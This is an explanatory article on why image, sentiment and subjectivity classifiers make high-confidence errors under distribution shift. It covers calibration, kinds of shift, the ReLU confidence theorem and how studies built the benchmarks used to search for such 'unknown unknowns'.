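# Confident errors under distribution shift in image, sentiment and subjectivity classifiers

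## What a confident error is and what counts as a shift

A classifier is a program that learns from correctly labeled examples to assign each input one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers also give a probability for the label they choose, and people tend to use that probability to judge how far to trust the prediction. A confident error is a wrong prediction to which the classifier gives a high probability. Such errors can occur on any data, but they are a particular danger under distribution shift, which is any difference between the training data and the data in use.

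### Three tasks

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses an algorithm to search for confident errors in image, sentiment and subjectivity classifiers. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) reuses the same datasets, so the three tasks recur in this literature.

In image classification, the label names what a picture shows. Both studies use the same dataset of 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, so there are only two labels, whereas a general-purpose image classifier may have a thousand.

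A sentiment classifier labels a text positive or negative. The texts here are 10,000 sentences from film reviews and a larger set of Amazon reviews of books and electronics. Amazon customers rate products from one to five stars, so researchers have to decide which ratings count as positive. In several experiments in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) drop the three-star reviews and count four and five stars as positive. That choice is sensible, but a different one would change the labels of some reviews.

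Subjectivity detection separates sentences that state an opinion from sentences that state a fact. The data here are 10,000 sentences from film reviews and plot summaries. Review sentences count as opinion, and summary sentences count as fact. In *A Sentimental Education*, Pang and Lee (2004) used a subjectivity classifier to select the subjective sentences of a review and passed only those to a sentiment classifier. The sentiment classifier did about as well on these sentences as on the full review, and sometimes better.

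Fact-checkers, by contrast, prefer objective sentences. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), an entry to a yearly competition on automatic fact-checking, explains that an objective sentence can be fact-checked directly, while a subjective one must first be rewritten to remove the opinion. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a news verification tool that highlights the subjective sentences in an article, shows a confidence score and lets the user set the threshold with a slider.

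### From scores to confidence

Logistic regression and neural networks, two common types of classifier, first compute a raw score, which can be any number. A simple sentiment classifier might add up a weight for each word in the review, with weights above zero for words that were typical of positive training reviews and below zero for words typical of negative ones. The sigmoid function then squeezes the total, z, into the range from 0 to 1:

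P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 0.2 gives 0.55, and a score of 3.5 gives 0.97. A score of −3.5 gives 0.03, so the classifier predicts "negative" and assigns that label a probability of 0.97.

With more than two labels, the classifier computes one score per label, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Say a picture gets a score of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "rabbit". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between the scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities. The probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, so even a photograph of a lorry has its full probability divided among cat, dog and rabbit. Neither formula contains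 a term for how closely the input resembles the training data.

Confidence is the probability that a classifier assigns to the label it predicts, which is 0.67 for the picture above. This definition also applies to classifiers without a sigmoid or softmax, such as decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, and its confidence is usually the share of training examples ending up in the same branch as the input that have the predicted label.

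A confident error is a wrong prediction with confidence above a chosen threshold. With two labels, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so the threshold of 0.65 used by Lakkaraju and colleagues is low. Even if the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, about a third of the predictions just above it would be wrong.

### Two wrong predictions

In an invented example, a bookshop runs a sentiment classifier over its customers' reviews, and a member of staff reads every review that the classifier labels with confidence below 0.65. One customer writes, "The opening is fine, the rest less so." Another writes, "Beautiful cover, superb paper, excellent binding, and not one idea inside." Both reviews are negative, but the classifier labels both positive, the first with confidence 0.55 and the second with 0.97 because it contains so many words of praise.

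The first review goes to the staff member, who corrects the label. The second goes into the count of happy customers, and nobody looks at it again. The shop could raise its confidence threshold to 0.98, but staff would then read most of the reviews, which would leave little point in having the classifier.

People commonly have a human check only the cases a classifier is uncertain about, so confident mistakes go unchecked. In *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) give the example of a photo that may or may not show a cat, which a person is asked about only if the model is uncertain. The slider in the news tool has the same limitation, because raising the threshold removes the doubtful highlights and keeps the confident mistakes.

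Many papers call a confident error an "unknown unknown". In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) borrowed the phrase from the American politician Donald Rumsfeld and contrasted it with "known unknowns", the cases on which a model is uncertain. Bansal and Weld also point to the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who used the phrase in 2017 for errors caused by aspects of the world that a system does not model.

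### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are right. Where its confidence is higher than its accuracy, the difference is its overconfidence. For example, if 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.97 are right, its overconfidence is 0.17.

A well-calibrated classifier can still make confident errors. Out of 1,000 predictions made with 0.97 confidence, it gets about 30 wrong. Those errors could be scattered at random, or they could all be pictures of the same breed of dog, and the overall calibration figure would be the same.

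Calibration is a property of a classifier together with a set of data. González and colleagues define it this way, and they add that a classifier cannot in general be calibrated on two samples with different class proportions. Good calibration in the training domain is therefore weak evidence of good calibration elsewhere, and how weak depends on what has changed.

### Kinds of shift

A classifier's source domain is the data it learned from, and its target domain is the data people use it on. We write x for an input and y for its true label. The standard way to classify shifts is by which probabilities differ between the two domains and which stay the same.

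| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(x) | The right label for a given input, P(y given x) |
| Label shift | The proportions of the classes, P(y) | What the inputs of each class look like, P(x given y) |
| Concept shift | The right label for a given input, P(y given x) | Sometimes the inputs, P(x) |
| Missing subgroup | Part of a class has no training examples but occurs in use | Usually the meaning of the label |

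In **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the rule for labelling them stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. The pictures look different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. Text can shift in the same way. González and colleagues point out that after Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet in 2017, longer tweets became more common, but what makes a tweet positive didn't change.

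The claim that P(y given x) stays the same is about the true probability, and the classifier has only an estimate of it. This estimate may be poor for kinds of input that were rare in training, which González and colleagues note is a problem when those inputs become common.

**Label shift.** In sentiment data, class proportions can differ between product categories. In the Amazon reviews that González and colleagues use, 9% of book reviews give one star, compared with 19% of electronics reviews. Excluding three-star reviews, about 82% of book reviews are positive, compared with 70% of electronics reviews. People also use different words to write about books and electronics, so this comparison is not pure label shift. To isolate label shift, the researchers drew random samples from the positive and negative reviews separately and varied only the proportions.

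Label shift can make a classifier overconfident. Suppose that four out of five reviews in the training data are positive, and that a certain phrase is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The odds that a review with this phrase is positive are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Now suppose that only half of the new reviews are positive, while each kind of review keeps its usual wording. The odds drop to 4 to 1, and the correct probability is 0.80. Without an update, the classifier still gives 0.94, so it is overconfident by 0.14 on every review that contains the phrase.

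Label shift has several other names, including prior probability shift, target shift and class-prior change.

**Concept shift** is a change in the definition of the label. For example, raising the cutoff for a positive review from 2.5 to 3.5 stars changes the label of a three-star review from positive to negative, even though its text stays the same.

Subjectivity has the more difficult cases, because people disagree about what the word covers. *A Corpus for Sentence-level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (2023) presents labelling guidelines under which a statement of emotion does not by itself make a sentence subjective. The paper acknowledges that this may seem counter-intuitive, since earlier work widely used emotion as a sign of subjectivity. People also disagree about quotations. The sentence 'The minister called the verdict "a disgrace"' is objective under the criteria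 in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), another entry to the fact-checking competition, because only the view of the article's author counts. Someone who labels any sentence containing an opinion as subjective would disagree. A classifier trained on that person's labels could call the sentence subjective with confidence 0.97 and be wrong by the competition's rules, though right by the rules it learned.

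Concept shift can also be impossible to detect without new labels. The textbook chapter gives the hypothetical example of all cats suddenly being called dogs and all dogs cats, while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could tell from the pictures alone that anything had changed.

**Missing subgroups.** The training data may lack some subgroups of a class altogether. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on data in which all the dogs were black, so white dogs were new to it. They also removed subgroups of negative examples from the training data for film-review sentences. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) gives a milder example, in which Labradors and beagles dominate the training pictures and Chihuahuas and pit bulls dominate the test pictures.

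Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, call this case attribute generalization, where an attribute such as a colour or background never occurs in training but does occur in use. They distinguish it from attribute imbalance, where the attribute is only rare in training, and from spurious correlation, where the attribute correlates with one label in training but not afterwards. In practice these overlap. In the black-dog data, white dogs are missing and black fur also perfectly predicts the label "dog", so it would be hard to say which of the two causes the errors.

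A missing subgroup also shows that the boundaries between kinds of shift depend partly on what people record. González and colleagues discuss biologists who count plankton in broad classes. If one species multiplies, the mix of inputs within its class changes. If the biologists had labelled each species separately, the same event would be only label shift.

### Two meanings of "domain adaptation"

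Real domain changes seldom fit a single row of the table. When a sentiment classifier trained on electronics reviews is applied to book reviews, the vocabulary changes and the share of positive reviews rises. Some words may also change sentiment. For example, "predictable" is praise for a battery but criticism of a thriller.

Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on electronics reviews, tested it on book reviews, and called the resulting mistakes errors "introduced by domain adaptation". The wording is misleading because they did not adapt the classifier to book reviews. A better name for this cause of confident errors is unadapted transfer.

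In most of machine learning, domain adaptation means changing a classifier using data from the target domain, usually unlabelled, so that it works better there. González and colleagues use the term in roughly this sense, for research on classifiers that hold up under shift. A reader who confuses the term's two meanings could conclude that adaptation produces the errors it is supposed to reduce. Papers on adapting classifiers usually also measure unadapted transfer as the baseline that an adapted classifier has to beat, and they tend to list it as "source only".

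## Why a change of data leaves a classifier confident and wrong

A classifier computes its confidence using weights learned on the source domain. When those weights fit the target domain badly, a wrong label can get as high a score as a correct one would, and the sigmoid or softmax turns that score into a high probability. A change of data can cause this in several ways, which often occur together.

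### A missing subgroup

In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, every dog in the training pictures is black and every cat is white or brown. The classifier could use the shape of the nose, the whiskers or the eyes, but it may learn to rely on colour, which separates the two classes perfectly.

Suppose that the classifier has just two features. Colour is +1 for a light coat and −1 for a black one, and shape is +1 for a cat-like outline and −1 for a dog-like one. It computes

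score for "cat" = 4 × colour + 1 × shape

A light-coloured cat scores 4 for its colour and 1 for its shape, and the sigmoid turns the total of 5 into a probability of 0.993 for "cat". A black dog scores −5, which gives "dog" the same probability. A white dog scores 4 − 1 = 3, so the classifier labels it "cat" with confidence 0.95, because the −1 for its shape is too small to offset the 4 for its colour.

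The training data could not have prevented this error, because colour and shape agree in every training picture, so only the sum of the two weights affects the scores. A classifier with a weight of 1 for colour and 4 for shape would also give every training picture a score of 5 or −5, but it would correctly label the white dog "dog" with confidence 0.95. The two classifiers have the same accuracy and confidence on the source domain, including on pictures held back for testing, and their outputs differ only on white dogs and black cats.

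In real photographs, shape is harder to read than colour because it depends on the pose and on what the sofa hides, which favours giving colour more weight. If two features err independently and the classes are equally common, the correct weight for a feature is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of pictures in which it points to the right label. A feature that is right 98% of the time should have a weight of 4, and one that is right 73% of the time should have a weight of 1. Weights of 4 for colour and 1 for shape may therefore be sensible for the source domain.

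### Words that change sides

Some words are praise in one domain and criticism in another. "Lightweight", for example, is usually praise for a phone or a laptop and criticism of a film (Cui, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, *A Comparative Study of Pivot Selection Strategies for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*). *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) calls such cases "domain polarity-changes of words".

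Suppose that "lightweight" occurs in 9% of positive electronics reviews and 1% of negative ones. The ratio is 9 to 1, so the word gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.2. If the classes are equally common, a review with no other informative words is positive with probability 0.90. If film reviews show the reverse pattern, the correct probability for such a review is 0.10, so the classifier is wrong on nine out of ten of them while its confidence is still 0.90. If the word were instead equally common in positive and negative film reviews, the correct probability would be 0.50 and the classifier would be wrong on half of them.

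Other words in the review often keep the prediction correct. If "boring" has a weight of −3, a review that calls a film both lightweight and boring scores −0.8 and is classified as negative. A reversed word does the most harm in short reviews and in reviews that complain in words electronics customers rarely use, such as "plotless".

Words absent from the training data cause a different problem. Cui and colleagues point out that features from the source domain may not occur in the target domain. A classifier can still be confident in that case, because it typically starts from a score that reflects the class proportions in training. If 70% of the electronics reviews were positive, the starting score is about ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. A book review with no familiar words then gets the label "positive" with confidence 0.70, which is above the threshold of 0.65.

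A word's sentiment can differ between communities. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, estimated the sentiment of words in 250 Reddit communities. They started with ten clearly positive and ten clearly negative words, linked every word to others used in similar contexts, and scored each word by how likely random walks along these links were to reach it from each group. "Soft" was positive in a community devoted to women's perspectives and negative in one about sports, while "crazy" and "insane" were negative in the first community but not the second.

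The researchers also compared how pairs of communities rank the most emotionally charged words they share. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the women's community and the sports community was 0.41, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about 70% of word pairs in the same order. The correlation was higher, at 0.58, between the women's community and a men's community with which it often traded insults. This single comparison suggests that sharing a topic may matter more for the meaning of words than sharing an opinion.

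Words also change sentiment over time. In American English over 150 years, Hamilton and colleagues found that more than 5% of positive or negative words switched to the opposite sentiment, and that more than 25% of all words changed label if moves to and from neutral are included. "Terrific", for example, was once strongly negative. These labels were estimated by an algorithm, not judged by people. On modern text of about the same size as one decade of the historical collection, the algorithm ranked a positive word above a negative one about 84% of the time. The researchers reduced noise by averaging over thirty-year periods, but some of the apparent switches are probably estimation errors. These percentages are also of words, not misclassified texts, so a 5% reversal rate doesn't mean that a classifier would make confident errors on 5% of texts.

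*Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Dredze and Pereira, 2007) describes the obvious remedy, labelling new training data for every domain of interest, as impractical. This is one reason people reuse a classifier in domains where the words it learned are no longer reliable guides to the label.

### A change in class proportions

Label shift makes a classifier overconfident about any class that becomes rarer, and the effect can be large.

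Suppose that half of the training reviews are positive and that the classifier is calibrated. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If only 10% of the new reviews are positive, the odds of a positive review before reading it fall from 1 to 1/9. The correct odds after reading it are 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the label "positive" is right only half the time. In general,

new odds = old odds × (new class odds / old class odds)

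This formula assumes pure label shift. When positives fall from 50% to 10%, it gives these results for predictions of "positive":

| Confidence | Share that is right after the change |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |

An overall calibration check can miss a high error rate among predictions of one class. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of positive reviews and 90% of negative ones, always with confidence 0.9. If it is then given 1,000 new reviews, of which 100 are positive, it labels 90 of the positive reviews "positive", but also 90 of the 900 negative ones. Half of its 180 positive predictions are wrong, while 810 of its 820 negative predictions (99%) are right. Overall, it labels 900 of the 1,000 reviews correctly, so its accuracy equals its average confidence of 0.9 and the check shows perfect calibration.

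For this reason it helps to check each predicted label separately. Lakkaraju and colleagues search only the confident predictions of what they call the critical class, the label for which false positives are harmful. Someone counting happy customers would choose "positive" as the critical class and quickly find the 50% error rate, but anyone who checked only the negative predictions would conclude that the classifier was better than its confidence suggested. If the new proportions are known, the same formula can be used to correct the probabilities.

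### Inputs far from the training data

A classifier with a single weighted sum draws a straight boundary between two classes, and an input's score is proportional to its distance from that boundary. A score of 3 gives a confidence of 0.953. An input twice as far from the boundary has a score of 6 and a confidence of 0.998.

Higher confidence farther from the decision boundary is often reasonable, since extreme cases can be easy ones, but distance can also grow without any new evidence. Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up word weights from a starting score of zero, and somebody pastes the same review into the form twice. The score doubles from 3 to 6, and the implied chance of error drops from about 1 in 21 to about 1 in 400. Longer reviews that repeat themselves produce a milder version of this effect. A classifier trained on short tweets may also become more confident on tweets twice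 as long, simply because it adds up more words.

Neural networks have more complicated boundaries, but many behave the same way far from the data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

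According to the theorem, for almost every input x, the highest class probability the network gives to αx approaches 1 as the number α grows without limit.

The proof multiplies x by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, each class score is a fixed amount plus α times a constant. Unless two classes tie for the largest constant, the gap between the top score and every other score grows with α. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the top probability tends to 1. For example, if the gap between two classes grows by 0.2 for each unit of α, then α = 10 gives a confidence of 0.88 and α = 50 gives 0.99995.

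The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. "Almost every" excludes the directions in which two classes tie exactly. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. It establishes that the confidence no longer depends on any nearby evidence, but not that the confident prediction is wrong.

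To test this in practice, the researchers multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between about 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour pictures. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so the researchers moved those values back into it. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the corrected images still got a confidence above 0.95. This result goes further than the theorem, although a classifier is unlikely to receive scaled-up noise by accident.

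Some classifiers do not have this property. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes to the scores by an amount that fades with distance, so far from all of them every score is close to zero and every class gets about the same probability. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. With K classes, the probabilities all lie within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

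r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

Here γ sets how quickly the contributions fade, and A measures how strongly the training examples favour one class over another. For two classes with γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives a distance of about 2.2, beyond which confidence cannot exceed 0.55.

High confidence far from the data results from the choice of architecture, not from classification itself. Training can reduce the effect in ReLU networks but not remove it. When the researchers trained a network to give low confidence on noise images, the median multiplier rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for one set of pictures and stayed at 9.9 for another.

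A network that was less confident on inputs far from its training data might still be confidently wrong about the white dog. The picture may not be far from that data, because light coats and dog-like outlines both occur in it and only the combination is new.

### Inputs that belong to no class

A cat-and-dog classifier has to label a lorry as a cat or a dog, and a sentiment classifier has to assign a sentiment to a customer's question about delivery times. The classifier's confidence in such an error depends partly on the number of labels.

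Suppose an input belongs to none of the known classes and gets a score of 1 for one label and 0 for the others. Softmax gives the top label 0.73 if there are two labels, but only 0.003 if there are a thousand, because the other 999 share the rest. To reach a confidence of 0.65, the top label needs a lead of 0.6 with two labels and 7.5 with a thousand. Sentiment and subjectivity classifiers usually have two or three labels, so a small accidental lead is enough to reach that confidence.

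*Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, by Bendale and Boult, shows both outcomes with networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A picture of rocks was labelled "baseball" with a probability of only 0.15, and a fish of an unknown kind "hammerhead shark" with 0.25. Images that researchers had constructed to fool the network, and that look like neither object to a person, received the same two labels with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.98. One way to construct such an image is to lower the scores of all the other classes, which raises the probability of the chosen class without any better evidence for it.

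The rocks and the fish would fall below most confidence thresholds. But Bendale and Boult report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities for every class, and that a threshold helps but is a relatively weak tool.

Hein and colleagues measured average confidence on pictures that had nothing to do with the training task. They trained four networks normally, each on a different set of pictures:

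| Training pictures | Confidence on test pictures of the same kind | Confidence on unrelated pictures | Confidence on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.82 (handwritten letters) | 0.46 |
| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.73 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle) | 0.72 |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 0.95 | 0.80 (house numbers) | 0.83 |
| A hundred kinds of object | 0.75 | 0.57 (house numbers) | 0.61 |

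Confidence drops on the unrelated pictures, which gives some warning, but it doesn't drop nearly enough. The network trained on animals and vehicles averaged 0.80 on house numbers, whereas spreading its probability evenly over ten labels would have given a confidence of 0.10. For the average to be that high, at least 43% of the pictures must have received more than 0.65, and every one of those predictions was a confident error. The handwritten letters are a slightly unfair test, since an O looks like a zero and an I like a one. How strange an input looks to a person is a poor guide to the confidence it will get, since two of the networks were more confident on noise than on house numbers, even though noise looks less like a photograph.

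### Newer and larger models

These networks are small and date from 2018, but image classifiers still become overconfident under shift. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to fine visual detail, such as texture and noise, which can change with the weather, the lighting or the camera. A classifier that has learned to recognise vehicles partly by such detail can be confidently wrong when the detail changes, even though the vehicle's shape stays the same.

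To reduce this reliance, the researchers blur fine detail in some of the training pictures, using a method similar to JPEG compression. They report that their full method lowered one measure of calibration error by 40% on Camelyon17, a set of medical tissue images. The full method also changes what the network optimises during training, so the 40% can't be attributed to the blurring alone, though the paper reports that both parts are necessary. Strong filtering also made the classifier underconfident on its source domain, which suggests that the fine detail carried useful information there.

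Many of their tests use artificially damaged versions of small pictures, and the results may not carry over to large image and language models that are pretrained on huge datasets and then adapted to a task. Pretraining plausibly helps most with missing subgroups, because a large image model's pretraining data almost certainly included white dogs. But if someone then trains the model's final layer on pictures of black dogs and light-coloured cats, colour still separates the classes in that layer's training data. A large language model's pretraining data probably also included "lightweight" in both film and laptop reviews, and the model can use the surrounding words to distinguish the two meanings, which a sum of word weights cannot do.

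Other parts of the problem do not depend on model size. If positive reviews fall from 50% to 10% of the total, a calibrated score of 0.9 should become 0.5, whichever model produced it. A softmax over "positive" and "negative" also divides all of its probability between those two labels, even when the input is a question about delivery times, unless the designer adds a label such as "neither".

The ReLU theorem is harder to extend to transformers, the architecture of most large language models. It covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU units. Transformers contain attention and normalisation layers that do not divide the input space into linear regions, so the proof does not apply to them. This does not imply that transformers have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so their confidence has to be measured.

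### Why the confidence gives no warning

A light-coloured cat with its face turned away can have a dog-like outline. In the two-feature classifier, it has a colour of +1 and a shape of −1, the same values as the white dog, so both get a score of 3 and are classified as cats with a confidence of 0.95. On the source domain, this confidence may be well calibrated, because nearly every picture with these values shows a cat. If the target domain has 100 such cats and 300 white dogs, only a quarter of these predictions are right, but the confidence is still 0.95.

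No rescaling of the confidence can separate the cats from the dogs here, because any formula applied to two equal numbers gives two equal results. The classifier would need either a feature that it lacks or has learned to ignore, or true labels from someone else. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore rely on an oracle, a person or process that gives the true label of an input on request. They also explain why ordinary active learning doesn't help. Its methods for choosing which examples to label typically select those the model is uncertain about, so they would pass over the white dogs.

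However, the values a deep network computes before its final probability may help detect an error. Bendale and Boult use the scores for all classes just before softmax. A real image of a hammerhead tends to raise the scores for other sharks and for whales too, whereas an image made to fool the network may raise only one score. They measure how far an input's pattern of scores lies from the average pattern for its predicted class. This can reveal an error even when confidence is high, but they acknowledge that it may miss an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, such as another kind of shark. It could also miss a white dog that the network processes almost exactly like a cat.

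### Whether the errors cluster

If a classifier's confidence doesn't reveal its errors, someone has to look for them by labelling examples, which is easier if the errors lie close together. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors caused by biased training data occupy particular parts of the feature space, and that the searcher's features can describe those parts. They note that without suitable features, no search method would do better than picking examples blindly.

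Suppose a classifier has confidently labelled 1,000 pictures "cat", but 50 of them show white dogs, and there is only enough money to label 100 by hand. Labelling 100 at random finds five dogs on average. If 100 of the pictures show an animal on a lead, and 40 of the dogs are among them, labelling that group finds 40. But if the only features available for choosing pictures are equally common among the cats and the dogs, any group chosen by those features contains about 5% dogs, so labelling 100 pictures again finds about five.

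The main argument for expecting errors to cluster is that a systematic cause should have systematic effects. If the classifier mislabels one white dog because of its coat, it will probably mislabel the next one too. Lakkaraju and colleagues also cite Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, who observed such patterns when people searched for errors by intuition. That evidence is limited because people who search this way look for errors that fit a pattern they can think of, so they are less likely to find scattered ones.

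How well the assumption holds depends on the cause of the errors. Errors from a missing subgroup fit it almost by definition. Errors from reversed words fit it too, if the searcher can group reviews by the words they contain. Inputs that belong to no known class may form a tight group, for example if they are all lorries, or they may have little in common.

Finding one error helps least in locating others when the class proportions have changed. In the earlier example, half of the 180 positive predictions are wrong, but the wrong ones may have the same recorded features as the right ones. A searcher can learn that positive predictions have become unreliable, and that those made with lower confidence are even less reliable. But among similar reviews with the same confidence, finding one error gives no clue to where the next one is.

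Even when a subgroup is missing from the training data, a classifier may label some of its members correctly and similar ones incorrectly. Lakkaraju and colleagues group examples with similar features and similar confidence, but they caution that the examples in a group may not all be errors. The searcher treats the classifier as a black box and doesn't know which features it weighs heavily, so two dogs that look much the same to the searcher may differ in the one detail that decides the label.

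Researchers cannot properly test the assumption that errors cluster if they create those errors by deleting a subgroup from the training data, because the deletion itself puts many of the errors in one place. A fairer test would be to run a classifier on data that has shifted naturally, label a random sample of its confident predictions, and check whether the errors lie closer together than expected by chance.

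## Setting up a test: the data, the threshold and the measures

Testing a classifier for confident errors requires data that differ from its training data and an oracle to supply the true labels. It also involves choosing a critical class, a confidence threshold and a measure of the result. These choices determine which errors count, and studies using the same four datasets have chosen differently.

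### Four datasets and their labels

Bansal and Weld call the datasets Pang04 (subjective or objective sentences), Pang05 (film-review sentiment), McAuley15 (Amazon reviews) and Kaggle13 (cats and dogs). All four were collected for other purposes, and some of the labels are more reliable than others.

In Pang04, a sentence's label depends only on the website it came from. *A Sentimental Education* explains that sentences with subjectivity labels were hard to find, so the researchers took 5,000 movie-review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes and 5,000 plot-summary sentences from the Internet Movie Database. They describe the plot sentences as only "mostly" objective.

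A classifier can therefore do well on Pang04 by distinguishing reviews from plot summaries. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) lists groups of phrases that separate the two classes. A group that includes "the film" and "this movie" occurs 846 times in the subjective class and 134 times in the objective one. Another, which includes "his wife" and "their lives", occurs 323 times in the subjective class and 1,305 times in the objective one. Such phrases may partly explain why a simple word-based classifier reached 92% accuracy on Pang04 in *A Sentimental Education*. If a news article included the sentence "The film opens on Friday", the same classifier might confidently label it subjective.

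MPQA, a collection of 535 English news articles, would make a stricter test. According to *Basic tasks of sentiment analysis* (2017), people labelled its 9,700 sentences by hand, 55% of them as subjective.

Pang05 has a different weakness. For *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee (2005) downloaded 10,662 snippets from Rotten Tomatoes and gave each one its review's label. A snippet that praises the photography in an otherwise negative review is therefore labeled negative, and a classifier that labels it positive is marked wrong.

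McAuley15 comes from *Inferring Networks of Substitutable and Complementary Products* (McAuley, Pandey and Leskovec, 2015), which used 144 million Amazon reviews to help predict which products replace or complement each other. The pictures in Kaggle13 come from a pet adoption site, and staff at animal shelters classified them, according to Hugging Face, which hosts a copy. These labels are probably the most reliable among the four datasets, since people seldom disagree about whether an animal is a cat.

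### How researchers made the shifts

McAuley15 needs no manipulation, because moving from electronics reviews to book reviews already shifts the distribution. Bansal and Weld trained on 50,000 electronics reviews, whereas the original study by Lakkaraju and colleagues drew 50,000 reviews from the two categories combined.

For the other datasets, the researchers deleted part of the training data. In Pang04 and Pang05, Lakkaraju and colleagues picked the deleted subgroups at random. Bansal and Weld, who lacked the original code and data, rebuilt this step with a decision tree. They trained the tree on the full training set, randomly picked one of its final branches where most examples were negative, and deleted everything in that branch. In a hypothetical example, the branch holds all sentences that contain "dull" but not "funny". The remaining sentences would give a classifier little evidence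 that "dull" is negative.

Lakkaraju and colleagues kept only the black dogs and the non-black cats from Kaggle13. Bansal and Weld removed only the black cats. They asked crowd workers to rate each animal's blackness from 1 to 5, and counted an animal as black if it got a 5, which meant it had no patches of any other colour. The workers agreed closely on a sample of 100 pictures, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

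The two tests are quite different. In the original, colour alone is enough to separate the classes. In the reimplementation, brown dogs and brown cats both occur in training, so the classifier has to learn something besides colour to tell them apart. The missing group is probably smaller too, since most dogs and cats are not black. The classifiers also differ. Lakkaraju and colleagues mainly report results for decision trees, while Bansal and Weld used logistic regression for text and a small neural network for pictures. An error rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to what the other should have found.

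The critical class adds to the confusion. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, reused Bansal and Weld's files but describe the critical classes in a third way:

| Dataset | Lakkaraju and colleagues | Bansal and Weld | Maurer and Bennette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang04 | Objective | Objective | Objective |
| Pang05 | Positive | Positive | Negative |
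| McAuley15 | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Kaggle13 | Cat | Dog | Black cats |

One possible explanation is that Maurer and Bennette use "critical" for the true class of the misclassified inputs, and the other two studies use it for the predicted label. A black cat that the classifier labels a dog would then be the same error under both descriptions. This explanation works for Pang05, McAuley15 and Kaggle13, but it fails for Pang04, where Maurer and Bennette also report a deleted branch of mostly objective sentences, while Bansal and Weld report one of mostly subjective sentences. Anyone who publishes such a test can avoid the problem by stating both labels, as in "cats that the classifier labelled dog".

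### Removed groups and natural shifts

A researcher who removes a group from the training data knows what is missing, but the missing group may not account for every error. Bansal and Weld show the first five errors that one search method found in Kaggle13, and most are mackerel tabbies near a cage. Tabbies are striped, so they don't belong to the removed group of all-black cats. To find out which errors the removal caused, a researcher could train a second classifier on the complete training data and run both on the same test pictures. Errors that only the first classifier makes probably result from the removal, but some may not, because two training runs always differ a little.

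Removing a group also creates the clustering that many search methods rely on. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, chose natural shifts for a related reason. Much earlier calibration work had tested classifiers on artificially damaged pictures, and findings from such pictures do not always hold for realistic shifts. This warning applies to Pang04, Pang05 and Kaggle13 only by analogy, because their shift comes from a missing group rather than damaged pictures.

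One of their eight datasets contains tissue images from five hospitals that stain their samples differently. The classifier learns from three hospitals' images and labels images from the other two. Another dataset contains retina photographs from the United States, India and France, taken with equipment ranging from high-quality scanners to mobile phones.

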